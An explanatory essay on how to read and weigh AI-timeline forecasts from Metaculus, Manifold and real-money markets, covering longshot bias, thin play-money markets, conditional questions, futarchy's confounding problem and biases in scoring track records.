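*Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* compared 64 yes-or-no questions that appeared on both sites. The mean Brier score was 0.084 on Metaculus and 0.107 on Manifold, a difference too large to put down to chance, although the author didn't choose the questions at random. In that sample, the site using points was therefore more accurate than the one using play money.

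The largest matched comparison comes from *Calibration City*, by a hobbyist who posts as wasabipesto. *Calibration City* compares 931 linked markets from Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket, using a score that favours platforms that were right earlier. Kalshi came out ahead by a few percent, but no platform won on every topic. Metaculus did best on science, and Manifold did poorly overall.

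Accuracy also differs among real-money platforms. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports lower Brier scores for Polymarket than for Kalshi in all seven of its state-level comparisons, by 0.006 to 0.031. But *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites a study by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 election cycle, in which Kalshi got 78% right and Polymarket 67%. PredictIt, which capped how much anyone could bet, beat both. The two results probably differ because the platforms listed different contests and the researchers measured accuracy differently. Polymarket, which had the most trading, came first in one comparison and last in the other, so high volume doesn't guarantee the best forecasts. Low volume did hurt accuracy in Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days.

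Play-money markets with a well-run crowd can also forecast about as well as real-money markets. Hypermind, a play-money market, reported in July 2026 that it scored about the same as Polymarket and Kalshi under the same scoring method. This is the company's own claim, and the three sites weren't answering the same questions.

### Do these results hold for questions of several years?

All of these comparisons need resolved questions, so they are much better evidence about forecasts for next month than about forecasts for 2035. A donor to wasabipesto's project worried that accuracy on short, closed markets did not represent accuracy on the long-horizon AI questions he cared about, and wasabipesto agreed.

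*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* is the best attempt to measure the effect of horizon on Manifold, but it has its own problems. It scored markets on "skill", where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the share of similar markets that resolved yes. Three days after opening, markets that would resolve about a year later had almost no skill. The 4,215 markets tagged "AI" had a skill of 0.17 three days after opening and 0.64 three days before they resolved, as their Brier score improved from about 0.18 to 0.08.

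The author later withdrew the post to redo it. He had selected markets partly by how long they lasted and how many traders they eventually attracted, which nobody could have known when the early prices were set. The exact figures are therefore unreliable. But a price set by a few people in a market's first three days is unlikely to be very informative about an event a year away.

Manifold came close to running the ideal experiment. According to *Manifold (prediction market)*, in September 2024 it introduced a second currency, sweepcash, which winners could exchange for dollars. Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ* says that selected questions had a mana version and a sweepcash version on one page, with the same wording and comments but separate trades. The versions differed only in the stake and in who could bet, since users outside the United States couldn't bet sweepcash.

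Manifold's trial of cash markets ended on 28 March 2025, too soon for any multi-year question to resolve. The company had tried cash because, according to its *Why pivot*, the site "isn't working as a business". Manifold told investors that its first reason for stopping was regulation. Cash prizes had been a legal way around a federal ban on election and sports markets, and the ban had since weakened. Most cash markets due to close after 3 March resolved to a percentage, while the mana versions carried on. A cash bet on a distant milestone would have paid out according to that percentage, whatever happened later.

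### Cheap contracts and the lean towards YES

The best-documented error in real-money prices is that people pay too much for unlikely outcomes. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) collected daily prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts up to April 2025. Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, after fees. All the prices were from the last ten days before closing, when lost interest is negligible, so this bias adds to the one from locked capital.

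People who accepted somebody else's offer lost 31% on the average contract, while people who posted offers and waited lost 10%. The bias looked weaker in early 2025 than in 2024, so it may be shrinking as the market grows.

Jon Becker summarised his study of 72.1 million Kalshi trades on the discussion site frontpage. Contracts priced at 5 cents won 4.18% of the time, a loss of about 16%. People who bought YES at 1 cent lost 41% on average, while people who bought NO at 1 cent gained 23%. Becker concluded that the traders posting offers don't forecast better than the rest but simply sell YES to optimists. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, studied 41.6 million trades and also found that people bet too much on YES in markets that mostly settle NO.

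The gap between a 16% loss and a 60% loss probably comes largely from weighting. Bürgi and colleagues gave rarely traded contracts as much weight as heavily traded ones, and their cheapest group included many contracts priced at a cent or two, where losses are worst.

On Polymarket, the measured return on low-priced contracts depends on how purchases are weighted. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyzes 588 million trades on the platform. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3% when weighted by money spent, though the uncertainty range included zero. They lost 6.3% when every contract counted equally and gained 4.1% when every event counted equally. Results for technology contracts, which attracted about 1% of the money, also depended on the weighting.

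The overpricing of unlikely outcomes is small in points but large in proportion. If a contract on AGI arriving this year trades at 5 cents, the Kalshi evidence suggests a chance of perhaps 3% or 4%. The error matters more when a market has many unlikely outcomes. In a market on which company will announce AGI first, ten unlikely companies that are each overpriced by one point leave the favourite underpriced by ten points.

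Large bets don't reliably stop prices from being squeezed towards 50% either. Le found that Kalshi's political prices were squeezed more in trades of more than 100 contracts (slope 1.74) than in single-contract trades (slope 1.19). The pattern didn't replicate well on Polymarket.

### The "AGI When?" market

Manifold's *AGI When?*, the market on a demanding Turing test, shows what can happen to a play-money forecast over a longer period. Saved copies of the market show these figures:

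| When | "Expected" year | Total mana traded |
|---|---|---|
| About autumn 2024 | 2032 | 650,000 |
| Early April 2025 | 2031 | 970,000 |
| May 2025 | 2034 | 980,000 |
| Early 2026 | 2036 | 1.1 million |
| Early 2026, another copy | 2038 | 1.1 million |
| Copy saved in May 2026 | 2046 | 1.1 million |

The last figure is hard to date. That copy lacks comments that traders posted in February 2026, so it may be older than it looks. If it is, the expected year rose to 2046 and then fell by eight or ten years. Either way, AI was improving quickly throughout, and in summer 2026 Metaculus forecasters moved their own "general AI" date earlier, to 2030.

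The headline year of 2046 depends partly on how it is calculated. It is a mean over about 25 years, although the description says the market is meant to find the community's median. If 2049 is the last possible year, a mean of 2046 allows at most a 3/14, or 21%, chance that an AI passes by the end of 2035, because those years are all at least 14 years before 2049. In April 2025, a related Manifold market gave a 58% chance of an AI passing a similar test by the end of 2029. It is hard to believe that informed people became that much more doubtful while the news suggested an earlier date.

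Thin trading made such a figure possible. Between early April and May 2025, the headline moved by three years while total trading rose by roughly 10,000 mana, or about $100 at the old donation rate. In earlier comments on Manifold, traders said that they couldn't place limit orders, which wait at a set price, and that one person could swing the number if nobody was ready to push it back. One trader noted that 2043 was priced at three times as much as 2042 or 2044, and that it jumped to 13% as they were writing. If 2043 rises from 4% to 13% and the nine points come from years around 2031, the expected year moves more than a year later.

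People also seem to have lost interest. The market took in about 320,000 mana between autumn 2024 and April 2025, but only about 130,000 over most of the following year. The number of traders stayed at 1,100 throughout.

The market's description is the same in every copy and still calls its criteria a draft, but some traders came to read those criteria differently. One Manifold trader sold his shares in early 2026 after concluding that the market depended on someone bothering to run the test and on a leading model being built to pass as human, which AI companies train their models not to do. He expected this to delay the answer by years, whatever AI could do. That is a sensible reason to forecast a later date, but it is unrelated to when AGI arrives.

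The most likely explanation is that some traders shifted their bets to later years because they doubted anyone would run the test, and too few people were trading to notice how far the mean had moved. A few large accounts may have caused the rest of the shift, but confirming that would require checking the individual trades. RemNi's orphaned AGI markets might have inherited the problem, since one proposal was to make them copy this market.

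### Why nobody corrected it

Even if 2046 was much too late, traders may have had little reason to correct it, because buying the early years cheaply and waiting would have tied up mana they could use in other markets.

Manifold has tried to remove the cost of tying up mana by offering loans. Its older system let users borrow back 1% of a position each day, interest-free. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* considers a trader who values tomorrow's mana at 99% of today's. With these loans, she loses 6.6 mana in present value on a fair 100-mana bet on a coin flip. If Manifold instead paid 1% a day on the position, she would lose only 0.07. Loans could remove the whole cost only if they returned the full stake immediately.

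In January 2026, Manifold added larger loans, up to a user's whole net worth, at 0.03% interest a day (*New financial system*, 2026). Over four years, a loan of 100 mana grows to about 155 if the interest compounds. Borrowing to buy a share that is certain to pay 100 mana in four years is therefore profitable only if the share costs less than about 65. Manifold also caps loans on any one market at 5% of net worth. It offers new loans only for actively traded markets, so the neglected markets that most need correcting may not qualify.

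### When the three numbers disagree

Question writers can prevent some of these problems. On a play-money site, three or four deadlines will concentrate trading better than 25 separate years, and the headline figure should be a median. On Metaculus, a few short-term questions on the same subject give forecasters a reason to come back and revise their long-horizon forecast.

A reader with three conflicting numbers should first convert each to the probability of the same event by the same date. For Manifold, that means adding up the probabilities for the years before the deadline and ignoring the "expected" year. For a market price, it means correcting for locked capital.

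If a question resolves within about a year and people trade it heavily, real-money prices deserve the most weight, with points-based forecasts close behind. For deadlines more than two or three years away, points-based forecasts deserve the most weight, because real-money traders have to tie up their money until the question resolves. Reasonable weights are then three for points, two for the corrected real-money price and one for play money. These weights are a judgement, since nobody has a large set of resolved long-horizon questions to estimate them from.

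Suppose a milestone with a deadline four years away is at 20% on Metaculus, 24 cents on a real-money market that pays no interest, and 35% on Manifold. Adjusting for a 4% interest rate on savings lowers the 24 cents to 11%. The weighted average is then (3 × 20 + 2 × 11 + 35) / 6, or 19.5%, compared with 26% for a plain average of the three published numbers. If trades of a few thousand mana have moved the Manifold figure several points, the reader should drop it, which leaves about 16%. A gap from 11% to 35% is also a reason to reread the criteria, which may differ between the three sites.

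## Reading conditional questions

Before averaging several forecasts, a reader should check whether any of them holds only under a condition. People use the word "conditional" for four different arrangements:

- Question writers put an assumption into the wording, such as "if science continues without major disruption".
- A survey collects dates only for the futures in which the milestone happens, which leaves out "never".
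- A market refunds its traders if some condition fails.
- Somebody reads a forecast of what would follow a policy as advice on whether to adopt it.

### Dates that leave out "never"

The LEAP experts' median of 2050 for AGI is conditional on AGI arriving this century, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters the same two questions, and they gave a median probability of 80% and a median year of 2047.

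The overall chance by any year *t* is

P(AGI by year *t*) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by year *t* | AGI before 2100)

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The middle column reaches 62.5% in about 2057, which is the experts' overall median. The superforecasters' overall chance by 2047 is also 40%, so their overall median is later than 2047 too.

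The correction grows quickly as a panellist becomes more doubtful that AGI will arrive this century. If they give it a 60% chance, the middle column has to reach 83% for their overall probability to reach 50%. If they give it less than 50%, they have no overall median before 2100, however early their conditional median is.

A conditional median can also move earlier when a forecaster becomes more doubtful. Suppose she gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, a 40% chance of AGI between then and 2100, and a 20% chance of no AGI this century. Her median, conditional on AGI arriving this century, is 2050. She then moves 20 points from the later decades to "no AGI this century". Her conditional median is now the year by which she gives AGI a 30% chance, which comes before 2050. A newspaper that reported only this median would say that her forecast had moved earlier.

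Anyone following a panel over time should therefore track the overall chance by a fixed year. Metaculus forecasters can put probability beyond the last date on a question's chart, so their medians already account for the event happening much later or never. The comparable LEAP date is 2057.

The LEAP panel's earlier question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress caused a different confusion. Panellists forecast how the panel would later judge the matter, and the institute at first reported their answers as probabilities. The blogger titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. If everyone expects a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid", they may all think there is a 25% chance that rapid progress will be obvious to everybody, or they may all be sure that opinion will split and only a quarter will choose "rapid". In the second case, the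 chance of a majority for "rapid" is zero. The 2026 question avoids this problem because panellists gave the probability of a majority.

### Assumptions in the wording

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey that shows how much a few words can matter. The 2,778 respondents had published at leading AI venues and were randomly assigned different versions of the questions.

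One group of 1,714 respondents forecast when unaided machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Another group of 774 forecast when machines could do the same for every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Similar gaps appeared in 2016 (2061 for tasks and 2136 for occupations) and in 2022 (2060 and 2164).

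Only the first group, which was asked about tasks, had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This difference is unlikely to explain the gap, even if the second group expected a war or some other catastrophe to hold science back. In the reanalysis by Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the occupations forecast reaches 20% in 2051, by which time the tasks forecast is already above 50%. If both groups were forecasting the same event, the second must have given science less than a 40% chance (0.20 / 0.50) of avoiding a major disruption before 2051.

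The order of the questions seems a likelier cause. Before forecasting full automation, the occupations group considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one at a time, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Perhaps this made them more aware of the remaining obstacles. In a 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues also suggested that some people thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or forecast when employers would adopt the machines, although they were asked not to. The researchers didn't claim to know the reason.

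The researchers also answered in one of two formats. Half gave the probability that a milestone would happen within a fixed number of years, and half gave the number of years until it reached a fixed probability. For "every task", curves fitted to the answers gave an even chance in 34 years for the first format and 17 years for the second. The raw answers differ in the same direction. The median answer for an even chance was 20 years among people who gave a number of years, while the median among people who gave probabilities was only 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40.

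Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight. Adamczewski also pooled tasks with occupations and took the median of people's curves instead of the mean, which gives 2073. The same survey therefore supports 2047 for tasks, 2116 for occupations, or 2073 for the two pooled. Adamczewski found that news coverage had mostly repeated the tasks result, the earliest of the three.

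These dates are outdated, since researchers gave them when ChatGPT was less than a year old. The next edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, reports results from 2024 and has "sooner than we thought" in its title. Even so, according to Todd, researchers in that survey didn't expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

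The forecast dates have changed, but answers still depend on how the question is worded. In *FAQ*, which explains the surveys' methods, Grace says the team keeps every version of these questions because earlier answers depended on the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still lists this among the limits of expert surveys. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used both formats again to ask when AI might have experiences of its own. In one set of 377 answers from the public, the median was 2050, but a few extremely distant years raised the mean to 2118. The choice between mean and median therefore matters most when a survey collects dates.

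### Markets that refund a failed condition

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives a simple example of a refunded market in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. An imaginary contract is on whether Dynomight will come out against the sweetener aspartame by 2027, conditional on Dynomight revealing who they are. If Dynomight is still pseudonymous at the end of 2027, someone who bought at 12 cents gets that money back. Otherwise the contract pays $1 if Dynomight has come out against aspartame and nothing if not.

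A refund sounds harmless, but it returns the money without interest, and the trader can profit only if the condition holds. Let *c* be the chance of that, *q* the trader's probability for the outcome if it does, *p* the price and *β* the growth factor for savings. Buying beats saving if

c q + (1 − c) p > p β, or q > p (1 + (β − 1) / c)

So the no-trade band described earlier widens in proportion to 1/*c*. These are the limits for a contract at 50 cents that settles in four years, if savings earn 4%:

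| Chance that the condition holds | She buys NO if she believes less than | She buys YES if she believes more than |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42% | 58% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 20% | 8% | 92% |
| 10% | never | never |

If a market's condition has a 20% chance of being met, the price could stay at 50 cents even if every trader believes the outcome is 85% likely given that condition. Traders also have less reason to do research, because four times out of five the condition fails and they earn nothing from it. Conditional markets on AI often have unlikely conditions, such as a treaty or a pause in development, so their prices may be little more than the starting price set by whoever opened the market.

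Early refunds greatly reduce how confident traders must be to buy. If traders learned after one year that the condition had failed and got their money back then, the confidence needed would fall from 92% to 67%. A question writer can arrange this by giving the condition a much earlier deadline than the outcome.

A Manifold post, *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025), proposes getting rid of refunds. One market covers every combination of condition and outcome, and traders buy shares in the combinations. Suppose "condition and outcome" trades at 12 cents and "condition without outcome" at 8 cents. These prices imply a 20% chance of the condition and a 60% chance (12 / 20) of the outcome given the condition. With the same four-year wait, a trader who agrees about the 20% should buy the 12-cent share if she puts the outcome's chance given the condition above 70%. In a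 refunded market at 60 cents, she shouldn't buy even if she were certain of the outcome. But without refunds she also loses her money if the condition fails, so she has to estimate the condition's chance too.

### Five years after AGI

Metaculus forecasters stake no money, so they risk only their time on a question whose condition is unlikely to be met. Conditional questions can still be difficult for them because the condition may be a second question with its own criteria. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions about life after AGI, on subjects such as who will hold power. In summer 2026, Metaculus showed a median forecast that 39.7% of the US working-age population would have a job five years after AGI, with a range of 17.7% to 55.6%. The share has been roughly 60% in recent years.

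In the question about employment five years after AGI, the five years begin when the AGI question's criteria are met. Question 5121, the stricter of the site's two AGI questions, can resolve on a credible statement from a developer, so an employment forecast also depends on how likely the question is to resolve on a weaker system. Suppose a forecaster thinks employment would fall to 30% after an AI that really could do most people's work, but sees a 35% chance that the question resolves on something weaker, after which employment would stay at 58%. Her average is 0.65 × 30 + 0.35 × 58, or 39.8%. Someone who expects every AGI that meets the criteria to cut employment to about 40% would give almost the same answer.

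The schedule adds a condition that isn't in the titles. The series ends at the start of January 2036, so five years can pass after AGI only if it arrives by the start of 2031. The Metaculus median for general AI was 8 November 2030, so the chance of that is roughly even. Metaculus may extend the questions if AGI comes later, but if it voids them, the forecasts will apply only to a world in which AI advanced quickly.

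One question in the series can't be scored properly. In will_aldred (2024), *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, 142 forecasters gave a 2% chance. If humans were extinct, nobody would be left to award points, so a forecast of 0% earns the best score whatever the forecaster believes. The 2% may be sincere, but the scoring gives forecasters no incentive to make it accurate. Most of the series concentrates on futures in which humanity survives. In will_aldred (2024), *Five years after AGI, how happy will people be?*, for example, 47 forecasters expected a score of 5.18. For someone who thinks extinction is much more likely than 2%, that figure leaves out much of what AGI might do.

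Chaining conditional forecasts together can produce nonsense. In summer 2026, the median for "weakly general" AI was 3 September 2027, and 357 forecasters gave a median of 28.1 months from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI. Adding the two puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for "general" AI. Medians generally can't be added like this, particularly when the range for the delay runs from 8 months to nearly ten years. Different people also answered each question. A direct question about when superintelligence will arrive is a better source for that date.

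### Reading a forecast as advice

The economist Robin Hanson thinks governments should use conditional markets to choose policies, in a system he calls futarchy. Voters, through their representatives, would decide how to define and measure national success. Traders would then bet on that measure in two markets, one that counts only if the government adopts a policy and one that counts only if it doesn't. The government would adopt the policy if the forecast in the first market was higher, and bets in the market that didn't count would be refunded.

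The case for this is fairly strong. People who know something about a policy can profit by betting on it without winning office or being hired as advisers, and people who know nothing about it lose money. Markets already combine scattered information well, often better than polls, and it is harder for a party to slant a price than a committee's report.

But a government needs to know what a policy would cause, and a conditional price doesn't measure that. Dynomight explains that if P(A|B) is 0.9, someone who observes B should expect A with 90% probability, but this doesn't show what would happen if she *did* B. For example, Dynomight might reveal their identity to campaign against aspartame. The conditional price would then be high, even though revealing it hadn't changed anybody's mind about sweeteners.

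The same problem could reverse a decision on AI. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the next generation of AI systems will be hard to control and a 70% chance that it will be manageable. The government has better information than the public and is more likely to require licences if the systems look dangerous:

| | Hard to control | Manageable |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government requires licences | 80% | 10% |
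| Chance of a disaster with licences | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of a disaster without licences | 50% | 10% |

Licences reduce the danger in both cases. If the government required them regardless, the chance of a disaster would be 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 5, or 15.5%, and if it never did, 22%. But traders in the conditional markets would reason that a government that requires licences has probably seen something alarming. Their prices would be

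with licences: (0.24 × 0.40 + 0.07 × 0.05) / 0.31 = 32%

without licences: (0.06 × 0.50 + 0.63 × 0.10) / 0.69 = 13%

Both prices are perfectly accurate conditional probabilities. A government that followed them would reject a policy that prevents disasters.

Statisticians call this confounding, and it is why they don't treat a correlation as proof of a cause. Dynomight had made the same argument in 2022, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, and later found that several others had made it earlier. One earlier example is *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, which describes a hypothetical society that uses futarchy in the 2016 US presidential election and makes the wrong choice.

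Defenders of futarchy reply that confounding arises only if the government knows something the traders don't. If officials published their evidence just before deciding, or traded on it themselves, the prices would move to 40% against 50% or to 5% against 10%, and licences would look better in both cases. This works in principle but would be hard to do in AI policy, where the evidence may be a company's unreleased model or a classified report.

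*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) makes an efficient-markets assumption that the last person to trade knows the true expected effect of each option, given all the available information. Even if this holds, traders may have reason to mislead. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that in some decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the policy can profit by getting the worse option chosen.

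Suppose a government will choose whichever of two options has the higher market price, and the market pays traders for improving the Brier score of the chosen option's price. Option A has a 60% chance of success and trades at 55%. Option B has a 50% chance and trades at 30%. The last trader knows all this. If she corrects A's price, the government chooses A and she expects to earn (0.60 − 0.55)², or 0.0025. If she pushes B to 56% instead, the government chooses B and she expects to earn (0.50 − 0.30)² − (0.50 − 0.56)², or 0.0364, about 15 times as much. She can earn more on B because its price was further from its true chance of success, but only if the government chooses B.

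Random choice deals with both problems. If the government sometimes decides by lottery, and the market counts only those cases, the decision gives no information about hidden dangers and traders can't influence it. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson agrees that prices conditional on random decisions solve the confounding problem. Dynomight had also proposed randomising.

The objection is that a government would have to be willing to adopt or reject a law by lottery, perhaps 1% of the time, and a 1% chance that their trades will count gives traders almost no incentive. If refunds took four years, nobody would trade. If officials drew the lottery within a week and refunded voided trades at once, a trader could profit from buying at 50 cents if she thought the outcome was more than about 63% likely. That is workable, but it rules out markets in which traders wait years to find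 out whether a policy has passed. Some supporters suggest opening hundreds of markets on different questions and keeping one, chosen by lot, so that the same money can back bets in all of them.

Confounding seems to me a serious flaw in the markets that exist, because they almost never use lotteries.

Before treating a conditional price as advice, a reader should ask what else would probably be true if the condition were met.

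### Conditional trees

Confounding is not a problem when the reader only wants to draw inferences from events. If governments tend to require licences when AI looks dangerous, a licensing law is evidence of danger, and P(disaster | licences) is the right probability for an outside observer.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues use conditional forecasts to find events that would change people's minds about the risks of AI. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. An interview starts from a distant outcome, such as AI causing human extinction by 2100. The expert names a nearer event that would shift her estimate of that outcome. She then estimates how likely the event is, and how likely the outcome would be if the event did or didn't happen. The interviewer can repeat the process along each branch.

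Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance that an AI will run a profitable company without human help by 2028. She gives AGI by 2040 a 60% chance if that happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Her overall estimate for AGI by 2040 should be 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20%, or 32%. If she had earlier said 50%, at least one of her numbers is wrong. Conditional questions are useful for finding such contradictions.

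She can use the same numbers to estimate how much the question is worth asking. At 32%, she expects a Brier score of 0.32 × 0.68, or 0.218, on AGI by 2040. After learning the answer about the company, she would expect 0.3 × 0.24 + 0.7 × 0.16, or 0.184, an improvement of 0.034. A more dramatic event with a 1% chance might raise her estimate to 90%, but learning whether it happens would improve her expected score by only about 0.003, because it almost certainly won't happen. The best questions are those where either answer is reasonably likely and learning it would change the forecast a lot.

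McCaslin and colleagues had superforecasters judge how informative the questions were about extinction by 2100. By their judgements, the questions from the interviews that would resolve by 2030 were on average about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. Only eight superforecasters took part, and they were predicting how their own opinions would change, which people may not do well.

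METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute applied a similar idea to tests of whether AI can automate AI research. Eight experts and ten superforecasters forecast how much progress would speed up, and how this would affect society, if AI systems achieved various hypothetical results. The sample is very small, but the forecasters had to commit to what a test result would mean before it appeared. This is useful because people often disagree about this once the result is out and each side has a position to defend.

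## Judging a track record when most long questions are still open

The remaining check is a source's past forecasting record. Records on AI milestones are easy to misread because most long questions are still open, and those that have closed are mostly ones where the event happened early.

### Why early answers mislead

Suppose forecasters answer 100 questions of the form "When will X happen?" For each one, they spread their probability evenly over the next ten years, so each median forecast is year five. They are perfectly calibrated, so the events arrive evenly over that period.

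After two years, about 20 of the 100 events have happened, all of them before the median forecast date, by four years on average. Someone who looks only at the resolved questions will conclude that forecasters expected progress too late every time. The forecasters made no mistake, but the other 80 questions are still open and so aren't counted.

| Years since the forecasts | Questions resolved | Share that came before the median | Average gap from the median |
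|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 100% | 4 years early |
| 5 | 50 | 100% | 2.5 years early |
| 8 | 80 | 63% | 1 year early |
| 10 | 100 | 50% | none |

A fair test includes the open questions. It compares the share of all questions that have resolved with the probability that forecasters gave to the elapsed period. Here they gave each event a 20% chance of happening within two years, and 20 out of 100 happened. If 35 had happened, the forecasters really would have been too slow, since chance alone would rarely move the count by more than about eight. (That assumes independent questions. One strong AI model can settle several at once, so a count of 35 on AI questions would be weaker evidence than it looks.)

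The same test works on a single open question. In July 2023, the median for Metaculus' "weakly general" AI question was January 2026, equivalent to a 50% forecast that the event would happen by then. It didn't, unless judges later backdate the answer, so the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 at that checkpoint. One score is weak evidence, but a reader can score a hundred open questions this way without waiting for any to resolve.

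### Yes can come early, but No has to wait

A question like "Will X happen before 2034?" can resolve Yes on any day, but it can resolve No only when the deadline passes. Metaculus illustrated the consequences in 2024 with an example of 100 such questions, each with a 20% chance of Yes spread evenly over ten years. A perfect forecaster gives 20% to all of them, and an over-optimistic one gives 50%.

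After a year, about two questions have resolved, both Yes. The perfect forecaster's Brier score on those two is 0.64 and the optimist's is 0.25. The optimist has the better score until year ten, when about 80 questions resolve No at once. The final scores are 0.16 for the perfect forecaster and 0.25 for the optimist.

Metaculus' remedy is to wait until a question's scheduled date before counting it, even if the answer has been known for years. It did this when it compared AI forecasters with people, although at the time its public leaderboard still included questions that resolved early. The drawback is that a leaderboard for the 100 questions above would stay empty for a decade.

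*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) estimates this bias from 435,259 Metaculus forecasts on 2,018 events. Only 35 of those events, or 1.7%, had a scheduled date after August 2024, when data collection ended. Including them raised the frequency of Yes answers for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. A collection of long-range AI questions would contain a much larger share of such events, so the distortion would be larger.

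### Questions that drop out of the score

Most track records leave out voided questions, and even a small share of them can change the result. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) looks at Manifold markets on whether people would achieve their own goals. Of 6,475 markets, 92% resolved Yes or No, and in those, people succeeded 4.5 percentage points less often than the last price implied. That gap widens to 7.9 points if all the other markets are counted as No, and disappears if they are all counted as Yes.

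The missing 8% of the sample determined whether traders were judged badly over-optimistic or about right. For AI questions the missing share can be far larger, and it was up to 38% in Prieto's 2023 review.

Slow resolution causes the opposite error to early resolution. If an event has happened but nobody has closed the question, it looks as if forecasters expected the event too soon. In 2021 a man who had written many of the AI questions on Metaculus promised to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within a few weeks, and 18 months later he still hadn't done it.

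### Two older studies

A July 2021 analysis that Prieto cites covered 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, seven of which asked when something would happen. Six of those seven events came before the forecasters' median date, and five came before their 25th percentile date. On their own, these results make it look as if the forecasters greatly underestimated the pace of AI progress.

The analyst then ran a fair test on all 41 "when" questions, including the 34 still open. Forecasters had given 11 of them at least a 25% chance of resolving by the time of the test. Even at the lowest probabilities consistent with the published ranges, about six of those 11 should have resolved, but only four had. If anything, forecasters had expected events slightly too soon. Eleven questions are too few to settle the matter, particularly as commenters thought one of the unresolved ones should already have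 closed.

A separate set of 41 questions asked whether a development would happen by a given date. The analyst used the median forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life. Those forecasts implied about 17.5 Yes answers, but there were 11. If the questions were independent, the forecasts implied a 2.5% chance of a result that low. Early resolution adds Yes answers, so it can't explain the shortfall. But all of these questions ran for less than a year, and half ran for 77 days or less, so they are weak evidence about forecasts of distant milestones.

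The 2023 review has a better design for this purpose because its questions mostly asked for a number on a fixed date, such as a benchmark score, so an early event couldn't decide which of them got into the sample. Prieto found no overall bias, but only because errors in different directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated AI benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Some of the computing questions asked about a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, so the computing questions may not have been good measures of AI progress.

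Accuracy didn't fall between horizons of under a year and horizons of about two years, but this may not hold for longer forecasts. The tournament also had questions of more than six years, and those were the least likely to have resolved by June 2023.

The choice of sample affected another argument that year. Someone had claimed that Metaculus forecasts on yes-or-no AI questions were hardly better than chance. Metaculus replied that this claim relied on a small subset of its questions. On all 152 resolved AI questions, its forecasts were clearly better than chance, though worse than its average on other subjects.

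Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, since nearly all of their questions came due before or shortly after the release of GPT-4.

### The record on newer questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. On four AI outcomes, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts in the field 24.6%.

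One of the four was the gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to which superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%. This was a "when" question that entered the score only because the medal came as early as 2025, so a fair comparison should leave it out. The other three asked about scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Superforecasters gave these an average of 12.2% and experts 30%, so both groups still underestimated progress by a wide margin. The three results aren't independent, though, because the same improvement in language models raised all of them.

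Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Predicting no change works well on such questions over two or three years, but could do very badly over twenty years of AI progress.

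The question readers care about most is still open. Hadshar and the institute reported that superforecasters put the arrival of "advanced AI", defined much like Metaculus' stricter question, at 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. Experts said 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097. If such a system appears before 2029, it will be clear immediately that both groups were badly wrong, but if the superforecasters are right, nobody will be able to confirm it for over thirty years.

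Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting powerful AI soon. All the survey's questions had deadlines at the end of 2025, so early resolution didn't affect which ones were counted.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, 1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
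| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
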